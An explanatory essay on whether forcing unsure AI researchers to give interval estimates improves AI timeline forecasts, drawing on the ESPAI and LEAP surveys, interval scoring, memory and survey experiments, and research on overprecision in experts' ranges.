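# Do Forced Interval Estimates from Uncertain Experts Improve AI Timeline Forecasts?

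## What does it mean to ask an expert for a range?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, such as folding laundry as well as a shop employee or doing every job that people now do. Some forecasters extrapolate trends in computing power or test scores. Others ask the people who build the systems, and surveys have collected dates and probabilities from AI researchers since at least 2009. Many of these researchers feel that they cannot know the answer, but the organisers ask for numbers anyway, often several per question, to show how unsure each respondent is as well as which date she favours. Whether the extra numbers improve the forecasts depends a good deal on what counts as an improvement.

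Suppose a researcher receives the laundry question in 2023, as worded in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The system must match the speed and quality of the median clothing-store employee. The task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build such a system in under a year if it chose to. The researcher says "I have no idea when." The organisers then ask how many years it will take until the task has a small chance (10%), an even chance (50%) and a high chance (90%) of being feasible. She thinks about it and settles on 2030, 2038 and 2050.

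A range, or "interval estimate" in statistics, is a lower and an upper value that an expert expects to contain the truth with a stated probability. For example, an expert might give a 10% probability that an AI milestone is reached by 2030, 50% by 2038 and 90% by 2050. Each of these years is a quantile, the value below which the truth lies with a given probability. Her 80% range runs from 2030 to 2050, because she puts 10% of her probability before 2030 and 10% after 2050. That last 10% includes any later date and the possibility that the milestone is never reached.

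The three answers are also three points on a cumulative distribution, a curve showing the probability that the robot has arrived by each year. The curve can rise or stay flat but never fall. The researcher has fixed its height at 2030, 2038 and 2050. She has put 40% of her probability into the eight years after 2030 and 40% into the twelve years after that, but she hasn't said whether 2031 is likelier than 2036. Analysts fill in the rest of the curve. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each respondent's three points. Because it has only two parameters, the fitted curve usually passes near the three points but not exactly through them.

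If she had given a single year, it would have been a point forecast, which is more ambiguous than it looks. A researcher who answers "2038" may mean the year that AI is as likely to arrive before as after, the single most likely year, or the year by which she would be surprised not to have seen it. These can be decades apart if she thinks a very late arrival is possible. Asking for the 50% quantile removes the ambiguity, even if nobody looks at the other two numbers.

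Two recurring surveys collect answers of this kind from AI experts. One is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It goes to researchers who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. For each milestone, respondents give three pairs of a year and a probability. A random half supply the years for 10%, 50% and 90%, as in the example. The other half supply probabilities for set years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

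The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Roughly every month, the institute puts five or six questions to a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, as well as to members of the public and forecasters with strong track records (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). When the answer is a quantity, panellists typically give the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, and they can win prizes for accuracy.

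A LEAP range is therefore a 50% range. It should be narrower than an 80% range from the same person and should miss half the time, so a difference in width between the two surveys' ranges doesn't show that one group is more confident. LEAP's organisers also keep "never" out of the range. For the question on artificial general intelligence in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists gave the probability that it arrives before 2100, and then the year it would arrive if it does.

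### Hit rate, calibration and width

Suppose the laundry robot becomes feasible in 2026, before the researcher's range of 2030 to 2050. This miss does not show that she was wrong to call it an 80% range, since 80% ranges should miss one time in five.

The hit rate is the share of ranges that contain the true value, so measuring it requires a batch of ranges. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so calibrated 80% ranges have a hit rate of 80%. The batch has to be fairly large, because ten ranges are too few to reliably distinguish a calibrated expert from an overconfident one. A perfectly calibrated expert who gives ten unrelated 80% ranges has about a 12% chance of six hits or fewer, while an expert whose "80%" ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time has about a 17% chance of eight hits or more.

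Asking a thousand experts the same question still does not test their calibration, because all their answers depend on one event. If all thousand answer "2030 to 2050", their joint hit rate is 0% if the robot arrives in 2026 and 100% if it arrives in 2035. A test of calibration needs many different questions with answers that somebody can look up.

Timelines are hard to test this way. If an expert gives the range 2030 to 2050, any result before 2030 can only be a miss, because the event would have to happen before the range begins. Someone also has to decide when the event happened. "One of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to" is a sensible definition of feasibility, but no news report will give the date when that became true. Murphy and colleagues point out that when a question is ambiguous, forecasters with opposite views can each claim to have been right, which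 is why LEAP's organisers show panellists the rules for settling a question before they answer.

A high hit rate is also easy to get. A range from next year to the year 3000 will almost never miss, but a reader learns almost nothing from it. An expert could even get a hit rate of exactly 80% by giving eight ranges so wide that they cannot miss and two so narrow that they cannot hit. Those ranges would meet the definition of calibration but would be useless. So judges of forecasts also look at informativeness, meaning how narrow or concentrated a forecast is, whether or not it is right.

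The two qualities conflict because an expert can always capture the true answer more often by giving wider ranges. Giving ranges too narrow for the stated confidence is called overprecision, and researchers usually find it when they test people's ranges against known answers.

### The interval score

To compare a narrow range that misses with a wide one that hits, one needs an exchange rate between width and error. The interval score supplies one. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set it out for forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths, and it works the same way with years. Take a central range from $l$ to $u$ at level $1-\alpha$, "central" meaning that the expert leaves equal probability, $\alpha/2$, on each side. If the true value is $y$, the score is

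$$(u-l) \;+\; \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) \;+\; \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0).$$

The score is the width of the range plus $2/\alpha$ times the distance by which the truth falls outside it, and lower is better. For an 80% range, $\alpha$ is 0.2, so each year of error outside the range adds ten points. The same year adds four points for LEAP's 50% ranges and twenty for a 90% range, so the penalty for a miss grows with the confidence the expert claims.

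Suppose the researcher has a colleague who also had no idea and gave an 80% range of 2025 to 2100, and suppose the robot arrives in 2026.

| 80% range | Width | Years outside | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 to 2050 | 20 | 4 | 20 + 10 × 4 = 60 |
| 2025 to 2100 | 75 | 0 | 75 |

The narrow range scores better even though it missed, because four years of error add less to the penalty than 55 extra years of width. The colleague's wide range would have scored better if the robot had arrived much later. With arrival in 2070, the narrow range scores 20 + 10 × 20 = 220, and the wide one still scores 75. The two tie if the robot arrives in the middle of 2055. If it arrives early, the wide range always scores worse, because its lower end is only five years before the narrow range's. One score is therefore hardly better evidence about an expert than one hit or miss, and comparisons should rest on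 averages over many questions.

The factor $2/\alpha$ is chosen to make honest reporting the best strategy. Suppose the researcher considers moving her upper end from 2050 to 2051. She loses one point for the extra year of width no matter when the robot arrives, but saves ten if it arrives after 2051. The change therefore helps only if she gives more than a 10% probability to such a late arrival, so she should keep moving the upper end outward until exactly 10% of her probability lies beyond it. The same reasoning fixes the lower end. Her expected score is best when she reports her true 10% and 90% quantiles, rather than widening the range to look safe or narrowing it to look expert. Statisticians call such a scoring rule "proper".

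Bracher and colleagues also give a real example in which hit rate and score rank two statistical models differently. The models forecast flu levels in the United States one week ahead during the 2016/17 season, and their ranges were about equally wide. One model's 80% ranges contained the outcome 88% of the time and the other's contained it every time, so the first looks better calibrated on hit rate alone. But the first did worse, at 0.35 percentage points against 0.25, on a weighted version of the score that combines ranges at several levels with the error of the median. Its misses added more to its score than its hit rate would suggest.

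The same arithmetic can score point forecasts. A bare guess of 2038, treated as an 80% range with no width, would score 10 × 12 = 120 when the robot arrives in 2026, twice the researcher's 60. This is harsh on someone who never claimed 80% confidence in a single year. The weighted score is less harsh because, for a forecaster who gives only a median, it equals the distance between the guess and the true date, here 12 years. Under both scores, the researcher does better because she added width around her guess, since her middle answer is also 2038 and 12 years out.

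### Three comparisons in one question

"Do forced ranges improve forecasts?" bundles together three comparisons, and the evidence for each is different.

A range almost trivially carries more information than a single guess, provided the range is at all calibrated. The less obvious claim is that thinking about how early or late AI might arrive also improves the best guess. To test this, an experimenter can randomly assign some people to give only a best guess and others to give a range as well, then measure whose best guesses are closer to the truth. Hit rates can't be used for this comparison because half of the participants give no range.

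Another distinction is between forced and optional ranges. Respondents must give a forced range to proceed, with no "don't know" option, but they can skip an optional one. Forcing a range changes who answers as well as what they answer. If the people who would pass have only noise to offer, forcing them to answer makes the data worse. But they may be careful people, in which case the optional survey is misleading because it overrepresents the overconfident. Ordinary survey data cannot show which is true, since people who pass give no numbers to score. ESPAI does not settle the question either, and its ranges are not strictly forced. In 2023 about 3% of the milestone answers were incomplete, and Grace and colleagues dropped them. They kept the answer "never" and entered it as 100 million years.

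Improving individual answers is also different from improving the combined forecast. Readers of a survey usually see a figure that an analyst has built from hundreds of researchers' ranges. This figure can be good even when the individual ranges are poor. If every expert's range is too narrow but the ranges are centered on different values, the average of their distributions is wide, and it may be about as wide as it should be. However, Murphy and colleagues cite a statistical result that averaging well-calibrated forecasts in this way produces a miscalibrated one.

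A range shows how uncertain an expert is, which a single guess cannot. Murphy and colleagues separate this uncertainty, measured by the width of each expert's range, from the disagreement between experts, measured by the distance between their middle answers. If a hundred researchers each give only the answer "2038", an analyst can't tell whether they are sure of that year or are giving the midpoints of ranges that run to the end of the century.

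## What happens when an expert who is unsure has to answer?

The researcher who said "I have no idea when" about the laundry robot could have stopped there and given no estimate. Made-up numbers are the easiest way to show how much that would affect the survey's result.

Suppose a survey asks ten researchers for the probability that the robot is feasible by 2040. Six are fairly sure and answer 90%. The other four think it could well take until the end of the century, and would answer 30% if they thought about it properly. The average would then be 66%. If the four skip the question, the average rises to 90%, although nobody's opinion has changed. If the survey forces them to answer and they write 50% because they have no idea, the average is 74%.

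In this example, even careless forced answers bring the average closer to what the group believes. Dropping someone from an average has the same effect as assuming she agrees with everyone else, which is a strong assumption about a person who has just said she doesn't know.

The group's belief may still be wrong. If the robot arrives in 2030, the six confident researchers had the better forecast, and the other four made the average worse. Whether forcing experts to answer improves a forecast therefore depends on how much the experts who would otherwise skip the question know, compared with those who would answer anyway.

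### Free and forced answers in memory tests

Psychologists have measured this using questions with known answers. In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) gave 71 students at the University of Haifa 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. Some students wrote in their answers and others picked from five options. Everyone first had to answer every question and rate how likely each answer was to be right. They then retook the test and could skip questions. This time, some students won a shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, while others lost ten for each wrong answer.

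Students who wrote in their answers got 46.7% right when they had to answer every question. When they could skip questions, 76.4% of the answers they gave were right under the lighter penalty, and 88.1% under the heavier one. But they got fewer questions right overall, about 38%. In round numbers, a student under the lighter penalty answered 30 of the 60 questions and got 23 right. Making her answer the other 30 added five right answers and 25 wrong ones.

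Letting these students skip makes sense for anyone who only wants reliable answers. But about one in six of the withheld answers was right. Blind guessing would almost never produce the right name or word, so some of the students who would have said "I don't know" knew a little.

Being allowed to skip questions did not improve the answers themselves. Only about 1% of them changed between the two rounds, so nearly all of the gain came from leaving out the doubtful ones. An analyst could have removed those herself by using the confidence ratings. Across both versions of the test, students had given an average confidence of 89% to the answers they later kept and 29% to the ones they later withheld. If students must answer every question and rate their confidence, the analyst can decide how strict to be after seeing the data, instead of leaving that decision to each student.

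This is probably the best argument for forcing experts to give ranges rather than single dates, since the width of a range can replace the confidence rating.

The argument holds only if confidence tracks knowledge, and sometimes it doesn't. In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 30 students a mixture of ordinary questions and "deceptive" ones, for which a wrong answer comes readily to mind. For example, many people confidently say that Sydney is the capital of Australia. On the ordinary questions, the option to skip raised accuracy from 27.9% to 75.0%. On the deceptive ones, it raised accuracy only from 11.8% to 21.0%, and the students lost about a third of their right answers by skipping. They required about the same confidence before answering either kind of question, because a deceptive question doesn't feel any different to the person answering it.

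AI timelines look more like the deceptive questions. Researchers often hear dates from colleagues and company heads, so an answer comes easily to mind, and none of them has been able to check a long series of forecasts about human-level AI against what happened. The comparison is loose, since a forecaster has no stored fact to remember. But if it holds, letting experts skip the question would exclude those who are unsure without excluding many who are wrong. Forced ranges would have a problem too, because a narrow range wouldn't show that the expert knows more.

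People who aren't allowed to skip a question can still give a vague answer. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, studied how people choose between precise and coarse answers, such as "in 1863" and "in the 1860s". They proposed that people give the most precise answer that still meets some minimum level of confidence. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, added the requirement that the answer be informative enough to be worth giving.

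An unsure expert may have no answer that is both informative and one she is confident in. "Some time between next year and 2200" is safe but too wide to be useful, so in conversation she would say "I don't know". If she has to give a range, she must give up either confidence or informativeness, and someone who wants to seem useful will give a range that is too narrow. Requiring a range could therefore cause some overprecision, although these memory studies did not test that on forecasts.

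### "Don't know" boxes in opinion surveys

Survey researchers also worry that people tick "don't know" boxes to save effort. Krosnick and colleagues (2002) examined nine experiments in three household surveys that offered a "no opinion" option to only some respondents. People chose the option more often if they had less education, and more often late in the survey. That pattern fits low effort better than an honest lack of opinion. Leaving the option out did not make people's stated opinions less consistent over time.

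According to *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024), it became conventional wisdom that a "don't know" option shrinks the usable sample without improving the answers. The paper agrees that some respondents use the option to avoid thinking, but argues that the question should be reexamined.

The result applies only partly to AI timelines. Krosnick and colleagues studied attitudes, and people can usually work out whether they like a tax by thinking about it for another minute, but another minute of thought about laundry robots may turn up nothing. The finding is still a reason not to read every "don't know" as careful humility, since some people who tick that box are just tired.

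### "No idea" written as a number

When people must give a probability and have none in mind, many write 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?*, argued that such people often mean "fifty-fifty" in its everyday sense of "who knows?". The survey records their answer the same way as a 50% from someone who weighed the evidence and found it evenly balanced.

In a timeline survey, this 50% is far from neutral. ESPAI's fixed-years questions ask for probabilities by set years, so 50% for "in 10 years" is an early forecast, while 50% for "in 50 years" is a fairly late one. A respondent who writes 50% in all three boxes is saying that the robot has an even chance of arriving within ten years and no chance of arriving in the forty years after that, which hardly anyone believes.

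In fixed-probabilities questions, the survey supplies the probability and respondents give the years, so an unsure respondent can't fall back on 50%. She has to make up a number of years instead, and round numbers like 10, 20, 50 and 100 are the easy choice. Answers then cluster at those values, which statisticians call heaping. Someone who writes "50 years" in both 2023 and 2024 has also moved her forecast from 2073 to 2074 without meaning to.

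Survey researchers can ask people what they meant by their answers. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, asked older Americans for the chance that they would develop dementia or need long-term care, then followed up by letting them give a range of probabilities. Nearly half had a range in mind rather than a single number. Almost a third of those with a single number in mind had rounded it.

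This range covers probabilities for a single date, whereas the range in the laundry example covers dates. An AI researcher who answered this way might say that the chance of a laundry robot by 2040 is "somewhere between 10% and 60%". The follow-up would help an analyst tell a considered 50% from one that just means "I don't know". The respondents were ordinary people thinking about their own health, so the share among AI researchers could be quite different, but a share close to zero would be surprising.

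ESPAI has no such follow-up, but some of the noise in its answers is still visible. Of 17,793 milestone answers in 2023, Grace and colleagues excluded 555 because they gave a milestone a lower probability of being reached by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. They excluded another 117 whose probabilities added up to 100%, from people who had made the first mistake elsewhere and had apparently split 100% among the three dates. At least these answers, just under 4% of the total, were noisy, and there may be more because a pure guess passes the check if its three numbers are in the right order.

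### Where reluctant researchers drop out of ESPAI

The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) opens with a note that many of its questions involve substantial uncertainty, followed by the request "Please just give us your current best guesses." The questions about dates have empty boxes for numbers and an optional comment space, but no "don't know" box.

ESPAI puts social pressure on respondents to answer, but it requires very few answers. In 2023, respondents could skip every question except one, which asked how good or bad the long-term effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be. HLMI is the survey's term for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

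That pressure seems to be enough to get most people to answer. Katja Grace, who has led every round of the survey, replied to its critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She reported that, on average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, not counting demographic, free-response and follow-up questions. The lowest rate was 90%, for the question about the year when machines could fully take over the occupation of "AI researcher".

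Oddly, AI researchers are most reluctant to forecast the job they know best, their own. Perhaps they know enough about it to see how hard the question is. Or they may have got bored before reaching it, since "AI researcher" was the last row in the 2022 questionnaire's table of four occupations with three boxes each.

Far more people disappear before they reach any question. The counts below are from the 2023 survey, as Grace and colleagues report them.

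| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had a working email address | 18,459 | |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 18% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 85% |
| Finished | 2,650 | 95% |

Overall, 15% of the people with working addresses took part. Grace says this is typical or high for a survey of this kind, and she is probably right, but experts who were reluctant to answer may be among the 85% who did not take part.

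Answers from the 10% who skipped the "AI researcher" question could have shifted the median only modestly. Even if they would all have given later dates than everybody else, the true median would be at about the 56th percentile of the recorded answers instead of the 50th. The 85% who never took part could in principle move the median anywhere, since they outnumber the respondents by more than five to one.

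Requiring people to answer before they can proceed can't affect the 85%, because the rule only applies to people already in the survey. It might even add to the 492 who opened the survey and left without answering anything. The first page of the 2022 questionnaire asks for dates or probabilities for human-level AI, so a researcher who thinks such numbers are meaningless can leave immediately.

Nobody knows how many nonrespondents stayed away because they felt unable to forecast, but the number may be small. Most people who ignore a survey email are busy. In 2022, response rates rose from 8% or 9% to about 17% after several reminders, which suggests that much of the early nonresponse was not a matter of principle.

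Grace defends the sample mainly against a different bias, that researchers who worry about AI might be keener to take part. The invitation guards against this by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". That wording hides the questions about risk, but a researcher who dislikes forecasting can still see from it that the survey is about the future. Grace and colleagues also compared respondents with non-respondents on gender, region, citations and workplace, and found, for instance, that people in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. None of these traits shows how sure someone is about AI timelines.

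There is some evidence that the survey reaches people without firm views. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. That figure would probably be higher if most respondents were enthusiasts with a favourite date.

Requiring an answer only affects experts who agree to take a survey, but payment can persuade reluctant experts to take it. In a 2023 pilot, Grace and colleagues offered $50 to one random group of researchers and nothing to another. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and using the results to estimate the bias from non-response. For timelines, this could test whether people who respond only when offered the extra money give wider ranges or later dates than people who would respond without it.

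### Do AI researchers have any basis for their numbers?

Some critics reject expert forecasts of AI entirely, even from a survey of 2,778 experts, because they think even AI experts have no valid technical basis for predicting the future of AI.

Grace gives two replies. One is that people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about it as a threat to humanity's survival, and the survey shows that this is false. She is right, and her point doesn't depend on the respondents' forecasting skill, since a survey of opinions is good evidence about opinions. But it doesn't help a reader who wants to know when robots will be able to do laundry.

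Her other reply is that a government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology relies on a guess about the future, even if nobody writes the guess down. She argues that when there are no trustworthy quantitative models, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. She says people should treat these forecasts as rough estimates, and she doesn't claim they are highly reliable.

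Policy has to rest on some guess, but it doesn't have to be the researchers' guess. Officials can also extrapolate trends, ask forecasters with good track records, or choose policies that would work whether AI arrives early or late. Grace and colleagues recommend combining several noisy methods. The researchers' estimates are worth including only if they add something to these other methods, and ESPAI gives some reason to doubt that they do. Small changes in wording can move its dates by decades, and Grace's own list of the survey's weaknesses starts with inconsistent and unreliable predictions.

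The objection is also too strong. Someone without a technical model can still know something, like the students whose withheld answers were right one time in six. A researcher who has spent years trying to get robots to handle cloth knows which problems remain unsolved after every attempt so far, and that is relevant to the date even if she can't express it as an equation. The fair way to settle this is to check whether researchers' past forecasts were more accurate than simple extrapolation on milestones whose predicted dates have passed.

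Even if the critics are right, their argument counts more against single dates than against ranges. A researcher who has no idea of the date can still give a 10% chance within three years and a 90% chance within two hundred. She can't justify choosing two hundred years over five hundred, but readers learn from her range that she can't rule out an early arrival, which they wouldn't have learned from a blank answer.

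The memory tests don't measure how forcing experts to give ranges affects the quality of those ranges, and neither does ESPAI, which let all respondents skip the date questions. Hit rates from a survey with optional ranges, such as AI Digest's 2025 survey, describe only the people who chose to give one. A survey could use the Haifa design to measure the effect, by asking every expert for ranges on questions that will resolve within a year and then asking which ones they would have skipped. If the ranges they would have skipped score about as well as their others, optional surveys lose useful forecasts, but if those ranges score much worse, the experts were right to want to skip them.

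## How often do experts' ranges contain the true value?

In 1969 Alpert and Raiffa reported a test in which students gave 98% ranges for checkable quantities. The ranges missed the true value 42% of the time instead of 2%, according to *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997). The students' 50% ranges were also too narrow, with about twice as many true values outside them as inside. Alpert and Raiffa begged people to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", meaning to move the ends of the range further apart, but ranges stayed too narrow even after warnings.

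Later tests have mostly produced the same result. *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) reports that 90% ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

In most of these tests, students answered trivia questions, so experts might do better on their own subject. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reviews the few studies that had tested this. Russo and Schoemaker asked managers about their own industries, such as petroleum and advertising. Önkal and colleagues compared professional currency forecasters with well-informed amateurs on forecasts one day and one week ahead. Tomassini and colleagues asked auditors to estimate account balances.

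| Study | Who gave the ranges | Stated confidence | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa | Students | 98% | 58% |
| Yaniv and Foster | People answering general-knowledge questions | 95% | 43% |
| Russo and Schoemaker | Managers | 90% | 38% to 58% |
| Önkal and colleagues | Currency professionals and amateurs | 90% | 40% to 56% |
| Tomassini and colleagues | Auditors | 98% | 93% |

The auditors stand out, but they had detailed training in giving probabilities and a chance to revise their answers. The study also had no novices for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether knowing about accounts helped.

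### Ranges at 50%, 70% and 90%

The auditors' 50% and 80% ranges tended to be too wide, while their 98% ranges were slightly too narrow. Budescu and Du (2007), in *Coherence and Consistency of Investors' Probability Judgments*, found a similar pattern when they asked people to forecast the prices of randomly chosen stocks. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020), the forecasters' 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges were about right and their 50% ranges were too wide. Budescu and Du describe most of the errors as slight.

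A forecaster's 50% ranges can be too wide while her 90% ranges are too narrow if she changes the width too little as the stated confidence changes. If her errors follow a bell curve, her 90% range should be about 2.4 times as wide as her 50% range. If she makes it only 1.6 times as wide, her 50% ranges might contain the true value 58% of the time and her 90% ranges 81% of the time. She would then be calibrated at some confidence level between 50% and 90%.

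If AI experts behave like these stock forecasters, LEAP's 50% ranges may be about right or a little wide, and ESPAI's 80% ranges are probably somewhat narrow. But Alpert and Raiffa's students gave ranges that were much too narrow even at 50%, so asking for 50% ranges doesn't reliably prevent overly narrow ones.

### IT professionals on their own industry

In autumn 2002, McKenzie and colleagues compared experts with novices by giving 40 questions to 43 information technology (IT) professionals, from companies such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Half of the questions were about the IT industry, such as what share of search-engine users used Google (then 55.1%). The other half were about the university, such as what share of its students came from San Diego (24%). Each group was therefore expert on one half and novice on the other, so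 differences in age or education can't easily explain the results. Everyone gave 90% ranges, after reading that about four of their 40 ranges should miss the true value.

On questions with a percentage as the answer, the experts' ranges contained the true value 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experts did know more, since the midpoints of their ranges were closer to the truth, but their ranges were also narrower, which offset this advantage.

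A range contains the true value when its midpoint is off by no more than half the range's width. Suppose a novice always gives her best guess plus or minus 12 percentage points, and an expert always gives hers plus or minus 6.

| Question | Novice is off by | Novice's range (±12) | Expert is off by | Expert's range (±6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | hit | 2 | hit |
| 2 | 10 | hit | 5 | hit |
| 3 | 20 | miss | 10 | miss |
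| 4 | 30 | miss | 15 | miss |
| 5 | 40 | miss | 20 | miss |

The expert's errors are half as large as the novice's, but her ranges are also half as wide, so both people's ranges contain the true value two times out of five. The expert's ranges would have contained it three times if she had used the novice's ±12, and all five times if she had used ±20.

The expert's hit rate doesn't reflect her expertise, but her interval score does. Lower scores are better, and she averages 120 to the novice's 240. She could have averaged 40 by giving ranges of ±20, so her overprecision tripled her score.

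The experts did slightly better on questions whose answer was a quantity, such as the number of personal computers shipped in 2001. Their hit rate was 43%, against 36% for novices, but still far below the 90% target. The midpoints of their ranges were again closer to the truth, but this time their ranges weren't narrower than the novices'. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students struggled to make their ranges wide enough for the IT questions, where the true values averaged more than 27 billion, and expect that experts and novices will usually have similar hit rates.

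McKenzie and colleagues then asked 136 other students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students expected a hit rate of 75% for experts and 48% for novices. Their estimate for novices was nearly right, but their estimate for experts was far too high. Readers of a survey of AI researchers could easily make the same mistake and overestimate how often the researchers' ranges contain the true value.

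### Why the ranges are too narrow

People may be judging from too few cases. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, imagine someone estimating the population of Burma. She recalls the populations of a few other Asian countries and bases her range on how much they vary. She uses these countries without bias, but wrongly assumes that a handful of cases varies as much as the whole group.

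Suppose she recalls three countries and gives their smallest and largest populations as a range she is 100% certain of. Burma is about equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in size among the four countries, and it falls outside her range if it ranks first or fourth. Her "100%" range therefore has a hit rate of only 50%. Hansson and colleagues got the same result when they simulated the process with real population figures. She would have to recall 19 countries to get a hit rate of 90%.

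Ranges at lower confidence also contain the true value too rarely. If she recalls four countries, her 50% range contains it 39% of the time because small samples tend to vary too little. The rate falls to 34% after also accounting for the sample being off-centre.

Experts know more cases than novices, so this account seems to predict that they should be better calibrated. It is still consistent with McKenzie and colleagues' result if the number of cases people can hold in mind at once limits their calibration. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) found support for such a limit in four experiments on single-number estimates. A model in which people recall a few cases when asked fitted their data better than one in which people have already formed a picture of the whole distribution.

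Random error in setting the bounds also lowers the hit rate, even if the average width is right. Suppose true values follow a bell curve around the midpoints of an expert's ranges, and she makes half of her 90% ranges half as wide as they should be and the other half one and a half times as wide. The narrow ranges have a hit rate of 59% and the wide ones 99%, for an average of 79%. Narrowing the ranges lowers the hit rate more than widening them raises it, because few true values lie outside a range of the correct width.

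That is still far from 44%. Soll and Klayman (2004), in an earlier paper also called *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found that random error contributes, but the main cause is that ranges are systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should be. On a bell curve, 90% ranges that narrow would contain the true value 49% of the time, close to what most of the experiments find.

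Yaniv and Foster suggest that people narrow their ranges because listeners want informative answers. In an earlier experiment, they showed people two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", and told them that the right answer was 159. 90% preferred the narrow estimate, even though it didn't contain the right answer. Precision can also be rewarded sooner than accuracy, since a listener can see at once that an answer is precise but may not learn for years whether it was right.

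In a 1997 paper, three groups answered the same 42 general-knowledge questions. The first group chose among ready-made ranges of different widths, as if a friend had asked them. The second gave 95% ranges, and the third gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus error. Their ranges contained the true value 55%, 43% and 45% of the time, respectively, and the typical widths did not differ significantly. People asked for 95% ranges apparently gave much the same ranges as they would have given a friend.

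The median person in the 95% group would have had to make all their ranges 17 times as wide to reach a 95% hit rate. Someone who put the population of the United States at 200 to 260 million would have to give a range from below zero to 740 million. The factor is so large because a few answers were far off. In 5.5% of cases, the midpoint missed the true value by more than ten times the width of the range.

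The ranges were still somewhat informative, because people's wider ranges tended to go with larger errors. The average correlation was 0.76 in the 95% group. Part of this correlation comes from the units, since both ranges and errors are bigger for the height of a mountain in feet than for a count of countries. Yaniv and Foster propose reading a range as a rough forecast of how far off the answer will be. In the 95% group, a typical error was about as large as the full width of the range.

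### Overprecision without a width to choose

If a wish to sound informative were the whole explanation, people should be well calibrated when they don't have to choose a width. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* by having participants spread their probability over fixed categories. They asked, for example, about the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in an American city, with categories such as "15 to 29 minutes", and took the true shares from census data. A good answer has to allow for the differences between commuters and for the chance that the participant is wrong about those differences.

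In the first experiment, which had 594 participants, stated confidence was about 10 percentage points higher than accuracy. The participants' distributions were about as spread out as the real ones, but they should have been more spread out because the participants didn't know exactly where the real ones lay.

The last experiment, with 960 participants, separated the two kinds of uncertainty. One group picked the category they thought was most common and estimated the chance that a random person would fall in it. Across six topics, their average answer was 41%, but the true figure for the categories they picked was 28%. Another group estimated the share of people in the most common category, whichever one that was. Their average answer was 42%, and the true figure was 41%.

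People therefore had a good idea of how much the world varies, but they made almost no allowance for having picked the wrong category. Suppose the most common category holds 40% of commuters, and someone is 60% sure that she has picked it. If she is wrong, the category she picked holds 20%. She should then give a probability of 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 20% = 32%, but the participants mostly answered as if they were sure, which here would mean saying 40%.

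The participants had some awareness of their ignorance. When Soll and colleagues asked some of them how confident they were in their choice of category, those who felt unsure gave lower probabilities. But those who felt very sure gave higher probabilities than the other group's estimates of the share. That can't be right, because even certainty about the category can only raise the probability to the share.

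An AI researcher could make the same error with dates. She might estimate from past robotics projects that a laundry robot will take between 7 and 27 years. That range accounts for how well the project might go, but not for the possibility that past robotics projects are a poor guide.

### Are narrow ranges a mistake?

The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern object that narrow ranges needn't be a sign of overconfidence. They argue that people asked for a 90% range trade some accuracy for informativeness, as they do in everyday conversation. A plumber who promises to come "between nine and eleven" is more helpful than one who promises "this week", even if he is sometimes late. In Dorst and Mandelkern's simulation, people with perfectly calibrated probabilities who made this trade-off looked badly overprecise.

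Yaniv and Foster's finding about widths fits this well, although Hansson and colleagues' participants gave wider ranges when asked for a higher confidence level. People also don't fully believe their own ranges. McKenzie and colleagues note that when researchers ask people how many of their ranges contain the truth, the answers consistently fall between the stated confidence and the actual hit rate.

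People overestimate their hit rate even when they have nothing to gain from a narrow range. Soll and colleagues' participants had no width to choose and could earn a bonus for accuracy, yet they were overconfident by 10 to 13 points, compared with 46 points for McKenzie and colleagues' experts on percentage questions. The tasks were too different to subtract one figure from the other, but the incentive to give narrow ranges may well account for a large part of the overprecision in ranges, though probably not all of it.

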